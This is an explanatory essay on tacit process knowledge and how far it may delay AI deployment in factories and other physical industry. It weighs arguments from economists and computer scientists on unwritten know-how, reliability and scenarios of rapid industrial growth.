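# Tacit process knowledge and the speed of AI deployment in physical industry

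## What tacit process knowledge is and how it could slow industrial AI

Tacit process knowledge is the know-how that workers and engineers use to make a product with particular equipment and materials, but have not put into words, or cannot. Every factory, refinery and machine shop relies partly on it. Philosophers, sociologists and economists have studied it since the late 1950s, mostly to understand how skills and technologies pass from one person or firm to another. It now also matters for artificial intelligence, because AI systems learn mostly from records. If the know-how that keeps a plant running is missing from those records, AI might take years longer to spread through physical industry than its progress on written work would suggest. The delay could also be very small, if the systems can acquire the know-how some other way or do without it.

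An engineer who prepared vehicle launches at Toyota has described the work of matching paint colours across a car's parts. Each new model brought five or six new colours. Toyota defined them in Japan, but plants in other countries often bought the materials locally, and the same paint formula could come out a slightly different shade on a resin bumper than on the metal panel beside it. The difference was hard to see, but it failed the launch standard. Engineers ran trials in which they changed a pigment ratio or a process setting, talked to the supplier about the resin, and repainted and compared test parts until the colours matched. This worked, but it regularly put pressure on the schedule. At the next launch, engineers repeated much of the work because the earlier results were scattered across reports, supplier emails, spreadsheets and the memories of the people involved.

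The main reason was budgeting rather than carelessness. Each launch's budget covered only that launch, with no money for recording what the next team would want to know, and the cost of rediscovering it went unnoticed in the usual rush before production. Someone could have kept the pigment ratios in a table. How far AI can get depends a good deal on whether most factory know-how can be recorded like this or the paint shop is an easy case.

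### Knowledge that nobody has told and knowledge that nobody can tell

The idea that people know things they cannot say comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist turned philosopher, who developed it in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) and *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). The later book contains his best-known sentence, "we can know more than we can tell". His example, which Bartholomaei (2005) retells in *To Know is to Be*, was that we can pick out a familiar face in a crowd at once but cannot explain how. Polanyi thought the same was true of skilled work. Swimmers stay afloat partly by never quite emptying their lungs, and most do not know they follow this rule. He thought modern industry still depended on such knowledge, and that it could pass only by example, from master to apprentice.

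In a 1962 article, Polanyi also offered an explanation for why people fail to put such knowledge into words. He distinguished what a person attends to from what the person relies on while doing so. A carpenter driving a nail watches the nail. The feel of the hammer in the palm guides each stroke, but the carpenter notices it only in passing, and will probably miss if he turns his full attention to it. People can report what they attend to but are unsure or ignorant about what they merely rely on. This explains why an interviewer can ask an experienced operator all the right questions and still learn very little.

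It may still be possible to extract knowledge that people cannot put into words. Bartholomaei points out that police forces long ago found a way to do this with faces, by having a witness choose from pictures of noses, mouths and chins until the combination looks right. This gives the police a usable record of a face that the witness still cannot describe in words.

Harry Collins is a sociologist at Cardiff University who came to the subject by studying how scientists learned to build a new type of laser. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, he divides what Polanyi had treated as one thing into three. One of them, *relational* tacit knowledge, consists of things people could describe if somebody made the effort. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviewers of the book, Collins says such knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason", for example because a firm keeps a secret or because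 the person who knows does not realise what the other person needs to hear. One scientist gave him an example, which von Hippel (1994) quotes in *"Sticky Information" and the Locus of Problem Solving*. The scientist said that copying a gravitational-wave detector exactly is very hard because success may depend on how its builder glued the transducers, and the builder may forget to mention that the technician always lays a copy of *Physical Review* on top of them as a weight.

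*Somatic* tacit knowledge is what a person's body can do but the person cannot describe. *Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a group, and people acquire it by living or working in that group. In an extract that Kiesling (2010) discusses in *New Work on Tacit Knowledge*, Collins classes balancing on a bicycle as somatic but riding it in traffic as collective, because the rider has to share other road users' sense of what is normal. In his industrial example, machines can take over much of a master baker's work, but judging how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still count as good is harder to automate, because the people who bake and eat bread share that standard.

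Collins holds that people can in principle spell out relational and somatic knowledge but not, "as far as we can foresee", collective knowledge. In practice the three kinds are hard to tell apart because they usually come mixed and feel alike to the learner, who in every case has to spend time with someone who knows. A plant manager may say, truthfully, that it takes five years to learn a certain press. From this we learn how long a person needs to spend with other people, but not whether that time goes on training the hands or on waiting for colleagues to mention things they could have written down.

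When applying AI, it helps to distinguish *unrecorded* knowledge, which someone could write down but has not, from *unrecordable* knowledge, which is hard to put into words. Relational knowledge is unrecorded. Somatic knowledge falls between the two, because a welder who cannot explain a hand movement can still make it in front of a camera or with a sensor on the torch. Records of what skilled people did, rather than what they said, are called behaviour data, and they make the boundary much less firm than it was in Polanyi's day.

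Plants also keep creating new know-how. In *Tacit Knowledge and the Future of Work Debate*, the MIT economist Michael Piore recalls setting out as a doctoral student to collect the blueprints he assumed came with new factory equipment and explained how to install and run it. He found a more improvised process. The engineers who had designed a machine, or the vendor's staff, first ran it alongside the plant's maintenance workers, then gradually handed it over to workers with less schooling. These new operators came to understand the machine in their own way, had great trouble explaining what they were doing, and often altered the machine to suit. Even a complete set of documents at installation would have been out of date within months.

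### Why firms leave know-how unwritten

Economists have been less willing than philosophers to treat knowledge as deep because nobody has put it into words. Cowan, David and Foray (2000) described *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness* as a sceptical economist's guide to the subject. As Kimble explains in *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge*, they divide knowledge into what people have already articulated, what people could articulate but have not, and what nobody can articulate. They set the last group aside as "not very interesting" and focus on the second. Whether a group codifies such knowledge, meaning that it records it in a form others can use, depends on the costs and benefits of doing so. On this view, much of what passes for tacit knowledge could be written down, but the benefits don't justify the effort.

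A team may work from a manual, a standard or a body of theory that its members know so well that they no longer consult it. A visitor who sees them coordinating without speaking may conclude that their knowledge is tacit, even though it is written down.

Writing down process knowledge still costs money. Before anyone can write the first entry, a group has to agree on terms and on how to divide up the problem, which can be expensive where people disagree. Later entries cost less, but somebody has to keep the whole record consistent as the work changes. Some firms also have reason to hold back, because a competitor can copy a written procedure more easily than an unwritten practice.

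Johnson, Lorenz and Lundvall (2002), in *Why all this fuss about codified and tacit knowledge?*, objected that the scheme fails to separate knowing facts about the world from knowing how to do something. They also argued that most useful knowledge loses some of its character when it is written down, and they saw no reason to assume that writing things down is always progress. Kimble supports them with the example of Xerox, whose early attempts at managing its knowledge recorded how the company thought its staff did their work but missed what the staff had worked out in practice, which later proved vital.

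The Toyota case closely fits the economists' account, including the missing budget line. If what gets written down depends on the cost and benefit of writing it, AI could change how much stays unwritten, because software that transcribes, sorts and uses a plant's records changes both. Lowering the cost of writing things down would help much less with the kind of know-how Johnson and colleagues had in mind.

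Eric von Hippel, of MIT's business school, defines the *stickiness* of a piece of information as the extra spending needed to move it to a given place in a form that a given user can use. This makes the difficulty of transferring knowledge measurable without settling whether it can be put into words. In *Collected Papers of Eric von Hippel*, he treats tacit information as one kind of sticky information. Information may also be sticky because there is so much of it, because its owner charges for it, or because the person who wants it lacks the background to understand it. Von Hippel cites a 1977 study by the economist David Teece of 26 projects in which firms moved a technology from one country to another. Passing on and absorbing the know-how that was not already in the machines, blueprints and specifications accounted for between 2 and 59 per cent of total project cost, with an average of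 19 per cent. Both sides in such projects were trying to cooperate, so the figure reflects the difficulty of transferring the knowledge as well as secrecy. However, it measures cost rather than delay, and the range is so wide that the average is a poor guide to any one plant.

Von Hippel's work with Marcie Tyre shows that information can be sticky, or hard to transfer, as a whole even when each piece is easy to transfer. They followed 27 breakdowns of machines that assemble circuit boards. Engineers moved the diagnosis between the plant and the development laboratory, two to three hours apart by car, about twice per problem on average and up to seven times. Any one fact about the plant would have been easy to send, but nobody could tell which facts mattered until someone had stood at the machine and tried things. The alternative was to send the laboratory a description of practically everything.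 An AI system that receives its information through a plant's documents is in much the same position as those engineers when they were in the laboratory.

Firms can pay to make information less sticky, and von Hippel expects them to do so where they will need the same information many times. A chip maker had good reason to build the rules of its manufacturing process into design software because every customer's chip had to follow them, whereas each customer's own requirements came up only once. Suppliers of industrial AI should likewise find it worthwhile to capture how a common type of pump or milling machine behaves long before they capture how one pump in one refinery behaves. People have to work out some knowledge place by place. Von Hippel describes research by Zvi Griliches on breeders of hybrid corn, who had to develop seed separately for each region because soils, rainfall and pests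 differed. The paint shops seem to be a similar case because they use local resins.

### Where AI meets this knowledge

Physical industry here means businesses that make, process, extract or build material things: factories, refineries, chemical plants, chip plants, machine shops, mines, power stations and construction sites. It excludes the same companies' office work. AI has four main uses in physical industry, and unwritten know-how affects them in different ways.

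When AI advises workers, gaps in the written record do limited harm because the workers supply what the software lacks. For example, a technician describes a fault to a chatbot, gets a list of likely causes and goes to look. Planning production, which includes scheduling jobs, ordering materials and timing repairs, depends more on the record. A schedule based on official machine speeds will fail if everyone on the floor knows that the third line jams in damp weather but nobody has recorded it. In process control, software sets temperatures, flows and pressures. If it does so without a person approving each step, which engineers call closed-loop control, a mistake can ruin a batch or injure someone before anybody steps in. However, control rooms store years of sensor readings and operator actions, so behaviour data are often plentiful. Somatic knowledge, which people hold in their bodies,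 matters most when AI controls a robot's movements. A person pushing in a stiff connector can feel when it is fully seated, but no manual specifies how much force to use.

How much tacit knowledge matters depends on how AI systems learn. Developers train a large language model by having it predict the next word or piece of a word in a text, then slightly adjusting its many internal values to make the right continuation more likely. Over trillions of words, the model picks up much of what people have written, including textbooks, manuals and machinists' forum posts. Later training uses people's ratings of its answers or tasks that a program can grade, and users can also give the finished model a plant's own documents. None of this directly supplies knowledge that nobody wrote down, although a model may infer some of it from physics or similar cases. In reinforcement learning, software tries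 actions, receives scores and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that scored well. It can learn without an explanation of the process, but someone has to define the score, and it may need a great many trials. Few trials are possible on a real furnace, so developers often train on a simulation of the plant or on logs of past operation. They can also train software to imitate what skilled operators did.

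Polanyi's observation does not settle whether tacit knowledge will slow industrial AI. Such knowledge was a serious obstacle for programmers who had to write out every rule, a problem the economist David Autor named Polanyi's paradox. Software that learns from examples or trials does not need written rules, but it does need the examples or a setting where it can fail safely.

### Measuring the brake

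To say that unwritten know-how slows AI down is to make a comparison. Take a plant and a particular use of AI, and count the time until that use becomes deployment, meaning a routine part of production and not a demonstration or a pilot. Then imagine the same plant, with the same budget, machines, staff and regulations, in which everything its people know is already available in a form the AI system can use. The brake is the difference:

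*brake = time to deployment in the plant as it is − time to deployment in the same plant fully documented*

When knowledge can't be recorded, the second plant is only hypothetical, because no document could contain what a welder knows by feel. The comparison still makes sense because it measures only how much sooner the system would have been working if it had not had to acquire that knowledge for itself. If the AI can manage without the know-how, there is no delay, however much of it the workers have.

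Tacit knowledge also causes no delay if engineers can record it while the project waits for something else. Suppose a refinery wants AI to control a distillation column, the tower that separates crude oil into products. The job needs new valves, which the refinery can fit only at its next planned shutdown, three years away. Recording what the operators know would take one year. If the engineers can do that while they wait, it adds no delay. If they can start only once the new valves are in, it adds a full year. People on site may complain about the missing know-how in either case, so a survey in which managers list their obstacles to adopting AI doesn't show which case applies.

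Some cases are hard to classify. Toyota's missing paint data count as missing know-how because a plant with documented processes would have had them, even though they were missing for budget reasons. A plant with no sensors on its old machines has an equipment problem first, but it may well also have a knowledge problem that will show only after the sensors are installed.

How much tacit knowledge slows deployment matters to a larger dispute about how suddenly AI will change the economy. Some people expect a gradual transition, in which factories absorb AI over decades and workers, firms and governments have time to adjust. Others think an industrial explosion is possible, with very fast growth of physical output once machines can build more machines without human labour. Unwritten know-how is one reason people give for expecting a gradual transition. It is an attractive reason because a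 determined enough investor or government might overcome the obstacles of money, old equipment and rules, but nobody can simply order a skill into existence. The argument works only if the delay from unwritten know-how is long compared with the other delays. It also matters whether plants can go through this delay at the same time. If ten thousand plants each need an extra year and all begin at once, the economy loses about a year. If they have to queue for the same few hundred engineers who know how to extract the knowledge, the last plant could wait for decades.

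## The case that unwritten know-how will keep deployment slow

Writers who expect unwritten know-how to cause a long delay have mostly given their reasons separately, and often about work in general. Put together, the reasons form a chain of four premises and a conclusion:

1. Much of the know-how that production depends on is unwritten.
2. AI models learn mainly from what people have recorded.
3. Acquiring the rest takes access to the particular plant, and physical trials there that are slow and costly.
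4. Production fails if one step fails, so a system that has most of the know-how is still not good enough.
5. Therefore AI will spread slowly through physical industry, however capable the models become.

Supporters of this argument can accept that models will soon reason better than any engineer and still expect a refinery to wait years before letting a model run a distillation column, because nothing the model has read describes how that particular column behaves.

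### Who holds which premise

In a 2014 paper, *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, the MIT labour economist David Autor used Polanyi's paradox to explain why computers had taken over much clerical and assembly-line work but little cleaning, caring or management. He argued that programmers "cannot specify what they cannot observe", as Serôdio puts it in *Is AI the new breadwinner?*. Autor also described two ways round the problem. Engineers can simplify the surroundings until the task needs no judgement, as car makers do when they deliver each part to a robot in exactly the same position. They can also have a computer learn the task from examples, though in 2014 Autor was unsure how far that would go.

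Autor has since changed his emphasis and no longer offers Polanyi's paradox as a limit on AI. The subtitle of his *The Labor Market Impacts of Technological Change* (2022) is "From Unbridled Enthusiasm to Qualified Optimism to Vast Uncertainty". In a 2024 essay for *Noema*, he wrote that earlier software was poor at tasks that need tacit knowledge, whereas AI can learn such tasks from examples.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the fullest version of the argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which had large effects only as people and organisations changed too. They expect AI's economic effects to take decades, partly because much of what organisations know is tacit. They are writing about organisations of every kind, and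 factories appear mainly in a historical example about electrification. In a September 2025 follow-up in their newsletter of the same name, they said they expected slow effects even if capabilities kept advancing rapidly.

Their 2026 updates keep this position but take their examples from office work. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor divide a software engineer's job into deciding what to build, building it and delivering it, and argue that AI speeds up only the building. In his July keynote to a machine-learning conference, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan lists tacit knowledge as one of four barriers, along with unreliable models, the work of connecting them to existing systems, and regulation. He names two fields, medicine and law.

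In *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* (The Gradient, 2023), the journalist Arjun Ramani and the AI researcher Zhengdong Wang doubt that AI will push growth per person in the leading economy above three per cent a year, a trend rate it has never exceeded. Tacit knowledge is one of many obstacles they list. The economist Tyler Cowen also writes about growth in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025), but he doesn't mention tacit knowledge. His reasons for expecting a relatively slow take-off include regulators' approval times, people at work who dislike AI, and slow-moving sectors such as government. He still expects AI to spread faster than electricity did.

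Only Dan Wang, who writes about technology and Chinese industry, focuses mainly on factories. In *How Technology Grows* (2018), he argues that the United States should keep its industrial base, and his claims there about know-how are not about AI.

| Writer | Subject | Parts of the argument supported |
|---|---|---|
| Autor in 2014 | Jobs across the economy | 1, and 2 for hand-written software |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Organisations in general | 1, 2, 3 and 5, and 4 as a problem of reliability |
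| Ramani and Wang | Economic growth | 1 and 2, 3 in part, and 4 between sectors of the economy |
| Cowen | Economic growth | 4 and 5 |
| Dan Wang | Manufacturing | 1 |

Applying the whole chain to factories therefore combines a claim about industry that didn't address AI with several claims about AI, few of which concerned industry. The combination may still be right, but each link needs checking against factories.

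### What is missing from the record

Dan Wang divides technology into tools, written instructions and process knowledge. Any firm with enough money can buy the tools for making computer chips. But he writes that people with detailed instructions who had never made a chip would probably "make a mess", because they wouldn't know small things such as how to store the silicon wafers, how to enter a clean room and how much current to use at each stage.

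In *AI and the manufacturing firm of the future*, a post on his blog Soft Machines, the physicist Richard Jones argues that a commercial language model can't tell anyone how to build an advanced factory because the knowledge isn't on the internet. Much of it, he says, is in the heads of engineers who have built and run one before. People who sell AI to manufacturers say similar things. Theo Saville, who runs CloudNC and so has machine-shop software to sell, makes the point in the title of his 2026 Fortune commentary, *The hidden bottleneck holding back American manufacturing isn't machines — it's knowledge*.

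It is harder to say how much know-how written procedures leave out. Serôdio reports that when chip makers move a process to a new plant with identical equipment and written procedures, the share of chips that work can start out tens of percentage points lower. He attributes the gap to the know-how of experienced engineers, who can recognise, for example, which pattern of defects on a wafer points to contamination. A gap that large would suggest that the procedures leave out a lot, but he gives no source for the figure, and small differences between supposedly identical machines could explain some of it.

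Brookings' *Why gen AI can't fully replace us (for now)* tries to gauge the importance of tacit knowledge from 102 randomised trials of programmes to help people find work. The programmes' design and setting explained about 30 per cent of the variation in results, and the commentary suggests that practitioners' unwritten skill may account for much of the rest. But the unexplained variation also includes measurement error and everything the researchers didn't record, and trials of employment programmes are very weak evidence about factories.

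In the same commentary, Jones states the second premise in its strongest form, that someone must extract tacit knowledge and put it into words before AI can use it. This is too strong, because a model can learn from behaviour data that nobody has described in words. Jones also expects successful manufacturers to capture the data their machines produce and train models on it. Narayanan and Kapoor claim more carefully that much organisational knowledge is not written down, "much less in a form that can be learned passively". For example, a model trained on the whole internet still hasn't been trained on a particular refinery's control-room logs, which the refinery may not want to share.

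Secrecy accounts for some of the gap. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced chips, protects much of its process knowledge as trade secrets, and Jones notes that it has a formal system for tracking them. An outside developer can't read those secrets, but TSMC can give them to a model of its own. So the premise that models lack access to the know-how is much stronger for a general model as released than for one that a manufacturer has connected to its own files.

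### Why acquiring the rest might take years

Narayanan and Kapoor compare two systems that improved with practice to show how slow learning in the real world can be. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Better software let self-driving cars drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data for improving the software again. But this process took more than two decades, because safety limited how much each round of testing could expand on the last.

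Factories have some of the same problems as the cars. If a batch takes a day, one production line allows at most 365 trials a year, and every failed trial wastes material and loses output the plant could have sold. Some trials are too dangerous to run. Narayanan and Kapoor also think the learning will have to happen separately in each sector and, for more complex tasks, perhaps in each organisation. If so, having a thousand chemical plants wouldn't make learning a thousand times faster, because lessons from one plant would be of little use in the next.

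Even if each plant has to learn separately, that doesn't show deployment will take decades, because plants can learn at the same time unless they are waiting for the same few engineers.

The decades in Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast come largely from a cause other than unwritten know-how. In the keynote, Narayanan says the slowest stage is when organisations rearrange their work around a technology, which he thinks has hardly begun even in software. For example, he says factory owners took about 40 years to learn to lay out their buildings around electric power. Nobody yet knew the right layout, so even the owners of a fully documented plant would have had to work it out. This kind of delay therefore falls outside the brake as defined earlier, although it may turn out to be longer.

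Ramani and Wang accept that AI could learn by doing once people put it to work, but they have doubts about cases where mistakes are serious, such as running a multinational firm or teaching a child to swim. Some industrial work is like this. A plant can't cause emergencies to teach a system how to handle them, though it can let a system practise matching the colour of a test bumper.

### When one bad step spoils the product

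In 1986 a rubber seal called an O-ring failed in cold weather and destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. The economist Michael Kremer borrowed the name for a 1993 paper, *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, about products that take many tasks to make, any one of which can ruin the result. He gave each worker a skill level, *q*, between 0 and 1. A *q* of 0.99 can mean that the worker has a 99 per cent chance of doing the task perfectly and a 1 per cent chance of making the product worthless. The expected share of the product's value that survives all *n* tasks is

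*q₁ × q₂ × q₃ × … × qₙ*

Kremer used the model to explain why firms tend to put highly skilled people together, and why small differences in skill can go with large differences in wages. It also shows how small failure rates add up when a product takes many steps. If a product takes 20 steps and each goes right 99 per cent of the time, about 82 per cent of products are good. At 95 per cent per step, the figure is 36 per cent. Chip wafers go through hundreds of steps. With 500 steps, 99.9 per cent reliability at each would leave 61 per cent of the output good.

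Now suppose an AI system takes over all 20 steps. It gets 18 of them right 99.9 per cent of the time, better than the workers did, but it lacks the know-how for the other two and gets each right only 80 per cent of the time. The plant's share of good products falls from 82 to 63 per cent. A new model that did the 18 steps perfectly would raise that share only to 64 per cent. The best reason for thinking that more capable models might make little difference to a factory is that the improvement comes in steps that were already going well.

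Cowen also appeals to the O-ring model. In Kremer's version every imperfect step lowers the result, but in Cowen's the worst performer sets the level for everyone, as a basketball team's weakest defender may do. Cowen expects the worst performers to be the humans who work with AI, so he thinks very intelligent systems would be partly wasted on us even if they had all the know-how they needed.

Narayanan's team tested AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps, using models that three leading companies had released over about 24 months. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. They counted an agent as more reliable if it gave consistent results, coped with small changes in its surroundings, detected its own failures, and failed in ways people could fix. These were not industrial tests, so the gap may be a different size in a plant,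 but the distinction between accuracy and reliability still applies there. If an agent always succeeds at the same 70 per cent of tasks, a manager can give it those tasks, but an agent that fails unpredictably 30 per cent of the time on every task is hard to use for anything.

The O-ring argument is weaker for a plant that keeps some of its workers. In the 20-step example, the manager could leave people in charge of the two difficult steps. If they got each right 99 per cent of the time and the AI did the rest at 99.9 per cent, about 96 per cent of products would be good, better than the workers managed alone. Inspection also helps. If a plant with 20 steps, each done right 99 per cent of the time, caught and corrected nine in ten faults after each step, its share of good products would rise from 82 to 98 per cent. Inspection helps less when a fault shows up only many steps later, as often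 happens with chips.

A few steps that depend on missing know-how can therefore keep a plant dependent on people for a long time without delaying the routine use of AI there. Those steps might matter a great deal for an industrial explosion, which requires machines to build machines without human labour.

### Where the argument is weakest

The conclusion that deployment will be slow depends mainly on the third premise, that acquiring the know-how takes slow and costly trials in each plant. It isn't enough that a plant's know-how is unwritten and that models lack it, because newly hired engineers also lack it, and nobody expects them to take decades to become useful. How far the third premise holds depends on whether the know-how can't be recorded or just hasn't been.

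Many of the supporters' examples involve knowledge that has not been written down but could be. A chip maker could record how to store wafers and how much current to use. Ramani and Wang say they are constantly surprised by how often an expert has a solid answer but "had not bothered to record" it, although they think a master chef or the basketball player LeBron James may be unable to explain what they do. Narayanan refers to tacit knowledge that people need to make available to the models, which they could hardly do if none of it could be recorded.

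Some of the reasons for leaving know-how unwritten may also apply less to AI. Serôdio's example is sourdough bread, which depends on the humidity of the kitchen, the temperature of the water and the microbes in the starter. A recipe could cover all of this, but it would take more work to write and would be tiresome to follow. A machine could easily follow a thousand-page recipe, but somebody would still have to measure the humidity.

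To outsiders, a secret can look like skill that can't be written down. Carthusian monks make the liqueur Chartreuse from 130 plants, using a 1764 recipe that only two monks know in full at any time. When the French government seized the distillery in 1903, a commercial firm tried to copy the drink by chemical analysis, and customers rejected the result. Serôdio cites this as an example of the power of secrecy. The difference between secrecy and unrecordable skill matters for forecasting deployment, because a rival without the recipe might need years of trials, while the monks could give it to an AI system in an afternoon if they chose to. Manufacturers who use AI in their own plants already have the recipe, as the monks do, but it may be spread across many people's memories.

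If the missing know-how is merely unrecorded, the third premise is weaker, because asking people, filming them and collecting their notes would replace a programme of physical trials. Supplying two missing facts could raise the reliability of the two weak steps in the 20-step example from 80 to 99 per cent, and the plant's share of good products from 63 to 96 per cent, without the plant having to learn those facts from failed batches.

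The third premise is stronger for know-how that can't be recorded, but its supporters disagree about how hard such know-how is for machines to learn. Ramani and Wang rely on Moravec's paradox, the claim that what people find easy, such as tying shoelaces, is hard for AI. Narayanan objects in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026) that nobody has tested the claim and that it mostly reflects which problems AI researchers have chosen to work on. If he is right, people's inability to explain a manual skill is a poor guide to how long a robot will take to learn it.

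Supporters can still reasonably reply that someone has to notice that know-how matters before writing it down. The engineers von Hippel and Tyre studied often couldn't do this until they were standing at the machine. Serôdio, drawing on Cowan, David and Foray, also argues that written records make unwritten skill more valuable, because somebody has to interpret them. An AI system with ten thousand pages of maintenance notes would still have to judge which page applied to the noise a pump was making.

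Dan Wang would probably reply that know-how changes too quickly to record once and for all. He points to the Ise Grand Shrine in Japan, a wooden building that its caretakers have torn down and rebuilt every 20 years for 1,200 years so that each generation learns how from the last. In a passage from his 2025 book *Breakneck* that Econlib quotes, he describes workers in the Chinese city of Shenzhen who make iPhones one year, move to a rival phone maker the next and then start a drone company. They develop new know-how on the job and take it with them when they leave. In a story from Wang's 2025 letter that the Lowy Institute quotes, someone at a San Francisco party told him not to worry about the future of manufacturing "because AI will solve it for us". If Wang is right about Shenzhen, an AI given the city's records once would still have to keep learning on the factory floor, as the workers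 do.

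## The case that AI will learn the know-how or do without it

People who expect unwritten know-how to cause little delay can accept the first two premises of the opposing argument. They dispute the third, that AI can get the missing know-how only through slow and costly trials in each plant. AI systems could learn on the job, as new employees do, and they have some options that new employees lack.

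### Five ways round the missing record

A manufacturer or AI developer could:

1. infer the know-how from behaviour data
2. have the AI direct people, whose hands supply the skill
3. let machines practise until they have a skill of their own
4. redesign production so that nobody needs the old know-how
5. copy what one site learns to all the others.

Inferring know-how from behaviour data means learning from what operators do without asking them why. Suppose a refinery's logs show that when a certain temperature rose slowly on humid days, the best operator opened a valve slightly, well before any alarm. Software trained to predict the operator's next move can learn this habit even if he never knew he had it. But the logs contain only what the sensors measured. If he was responding to the sound of a pump, the software can't learn that without a microphone to record it.

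An AI that directs people must tell them which connector to push in and when, but it doesn't need data on how a fully seated connector feels. The worker already knows that, or can find out in a few tries. The AI can therefore do without much of the somatic knowledge that makes robots difficult to build. Cameras on the workers would also produce behaviour data.

Machines can gain practice much faster than people because many of them can practise at once and pool the results. A thousand robots working round the clock for a week would put in 168,000 hours, about 84 years of full-time human work. The robots and the parts they break cost money, and practising in parallel doesn't help much with a process that exists in only one place, such as a particular blast furnace.

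Redesigning a process can avoid the need for some know-how. A car maker that shipped the same resin to every plant would have fewer colours to match. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) points out that production demands dexterity today because people designed every process around workers with hands. A robot doesn't need to learn to grip a drill and squeeze the trigger if engineers can bolt the drill to its arm. However, a new process needs its own know-how, which nobody has at the start.

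All the other routes are more worthwhile because a trained model can be copied. A master machinist can train only so many apprentices, and each starts from the beginning, whereas a company can send a trained model to ten thousand plants in an afternoon. The company can therefore afford to spend a lot on learning something once. Copying helps more when plants are similar, and would help less in cases like the paint shops with their local resins.

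### Machines that don't need instructions

The economists Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs argue that AI differs from earlier automation because it isn't limited to work that people can codify. Talamàs (2026), in *Transformative AI and Firms*, sorts automation technologies like this:

| | Codifiable work | Non-codifiable work |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Traditional robots | Physical AI |
| Cognitive | Enterprise software | AI |

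A traditional welding robot repeats a programmed path, but one controlled by AI might adjust to a badly fitting joint that no programmer had foreseen.

Ide and Talamàs argue that non-codifiable knowledge holds back the economy because the individuals who have it struggle to pass it on and have limited time to use it. Firms therefore ration it, for example by having junior staff handle routine faults so that the expert sees only the difficult ones. An AI system that had acquired the expert's knowledge could work on every fault at once, given enough computers, and the firm could stop rationing that knowledge.

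The system's knowledge may be as hard to explain as the expert's. Talamàs calls this "machine tacit knowledge", meaning knowledge in a form that machines can use but people can't read. A company could copy a skill to all its plants without anyone putting it into words.

Ide and Talamàs assume that AI can gain non-codifiable knowledge and work out what follows for firms, wages and trade. Their theory does not specify how long the learning takes, so it is equally consistent with a system that learns to run a distillation column in a week and one that takes ten years.

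### When knowledge can leave its owner

In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that a central planner could never run an economy well because much of the necessary knowledge is local. For instance, only somebody on the spot knows which lorries are travelling half empty this week. Hayek concluded that the person on the spot should make the decisions. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) ask what happens to this argument if AI can separate the knowledge from the person.

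Their model has a headquarters and two local managers. Each manager looks after an asset, such as a plant, that produces nothing without the manager's local knowledge. As long as the manager can't pass this knowledge on, output is higher if the manager owns the plant. Ownership gives managers a stronger reason to learn about their plants, and headquarters gains nothing from owning a plant it can't run without the manager.

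Once the knowledge can move, headquarters can own it together with the plant, and the choice depends on how much the plants gain from coordination. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig use *λ* for the factor by which joint direction raises the return on a manager's effort, and *α* for the share of the uncoordinated return that a manager could get without headquarters. Central ownership is then certain to produce more if

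*λ > 1 + 3α*

If managers could get 20 per cent of the return on their own, central ownership would be better whenever coordination raised the return by more than 60 per cent. It might still be better below that level.

This gives a manufacturer with many plants a reason to pay for extracting know-how even where each plant already runs well, but it also gives the people who have the know-how a reason to withhold it. In the model, managers who own a plant and know how to run it have something to fall back on if negotiations with headquarters fail. They lose that fallback when both the knowledge and the plant go to headquarters. A machinist who is asked to wear a camera may recognize a similar risk of losing bargaining power.

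Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe several ways AI makes knowledge easier to move. It can digitise old records and learn skills from machine readings, transcripts and recordings of where experts look. It can also find patterns that no person knew, so it may not need to recover everything the workers knew. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite the American chain Mrs Fields Cookies as an early example of central control. In the 1980s, a system at its headquarters told each shop when to mix dough, when to bake and when to hand out free samples. Software could therefore direct workers from a distance long before modern AI, although cookie shops are simpler than refineries and much more alike.

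They accept that people still have the advantage in dexterity and in rare situations that leave little data, which would include many emergencies in a plant. They expect this advantage to shrink but don't claim the transition will be short.

Hayek's argument may also apply less to factories than to markets. A commenter on Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* suggested that an advanced AI could work out what it takes to make a table without asking a carpenter, but might have no good way to find out how much somebody would pay for one. Most process knowledge is about materials and machines, which an AI with the right sensors can examine directly.

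### Output from AI-directed workers

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, describe three stages by which AI could transform physical production. In the first, AI directs human workers, who wear phones or other sensors. The AI watches them, advises each one in real time and looks for ways to improve the whole factory. In the second, robots replace the workers, and robot factories build more robots and factories. In the third, nanotechnology, extremely small machines do the building.

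The first stage matters most here because it needs no progress in robotics. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that it could raise physical output about tenfold:

*2 (more productive workers) × 3 (better-run organisations) × 2 (more manual workers) ≈ 10*

The first 2 comes mainly from studies in which a firm's very best workers produced 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average worker. The 3 is the gap between top firms and average ones. For the last 2, Davidson and Hadshar assume that many people who lose office work to AI move into manual jobs. They call their paper a rough research note and give no date or duration for the tenfold rise. They say only that firms could in principle introduce AI direction "quite quickly", depending on regulation and how well people adapt.

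The estimate assumes that AI can pass on whatever makes the best workers and firms better. Binder is much more cautious about this in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, a technical post supporting his article. He reports that in a typical manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile gets about 50 per cent more output from the same inputs than the average plant. He attributes only about a third of the spread between plants to things AI could change, such as management and workers' education, and the rest to location, pricing and measurement errors. On these figures the average plant would gain about 12 per cent, and replacing the estimate's multiplier of 3 with 1.12 would reduce the tenfold rise to about 4.5-fold. The two estimates aren't strictly comparable, because Davidson and Hadshar use firms further above the average.

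An experienced fitter can supply the skill that the AI lacks, but a former accountant can't. If millions of office workers moved into factories, the AI would have to supply much more of the know-how itself, or experienced workers would have to spend time teaching them.

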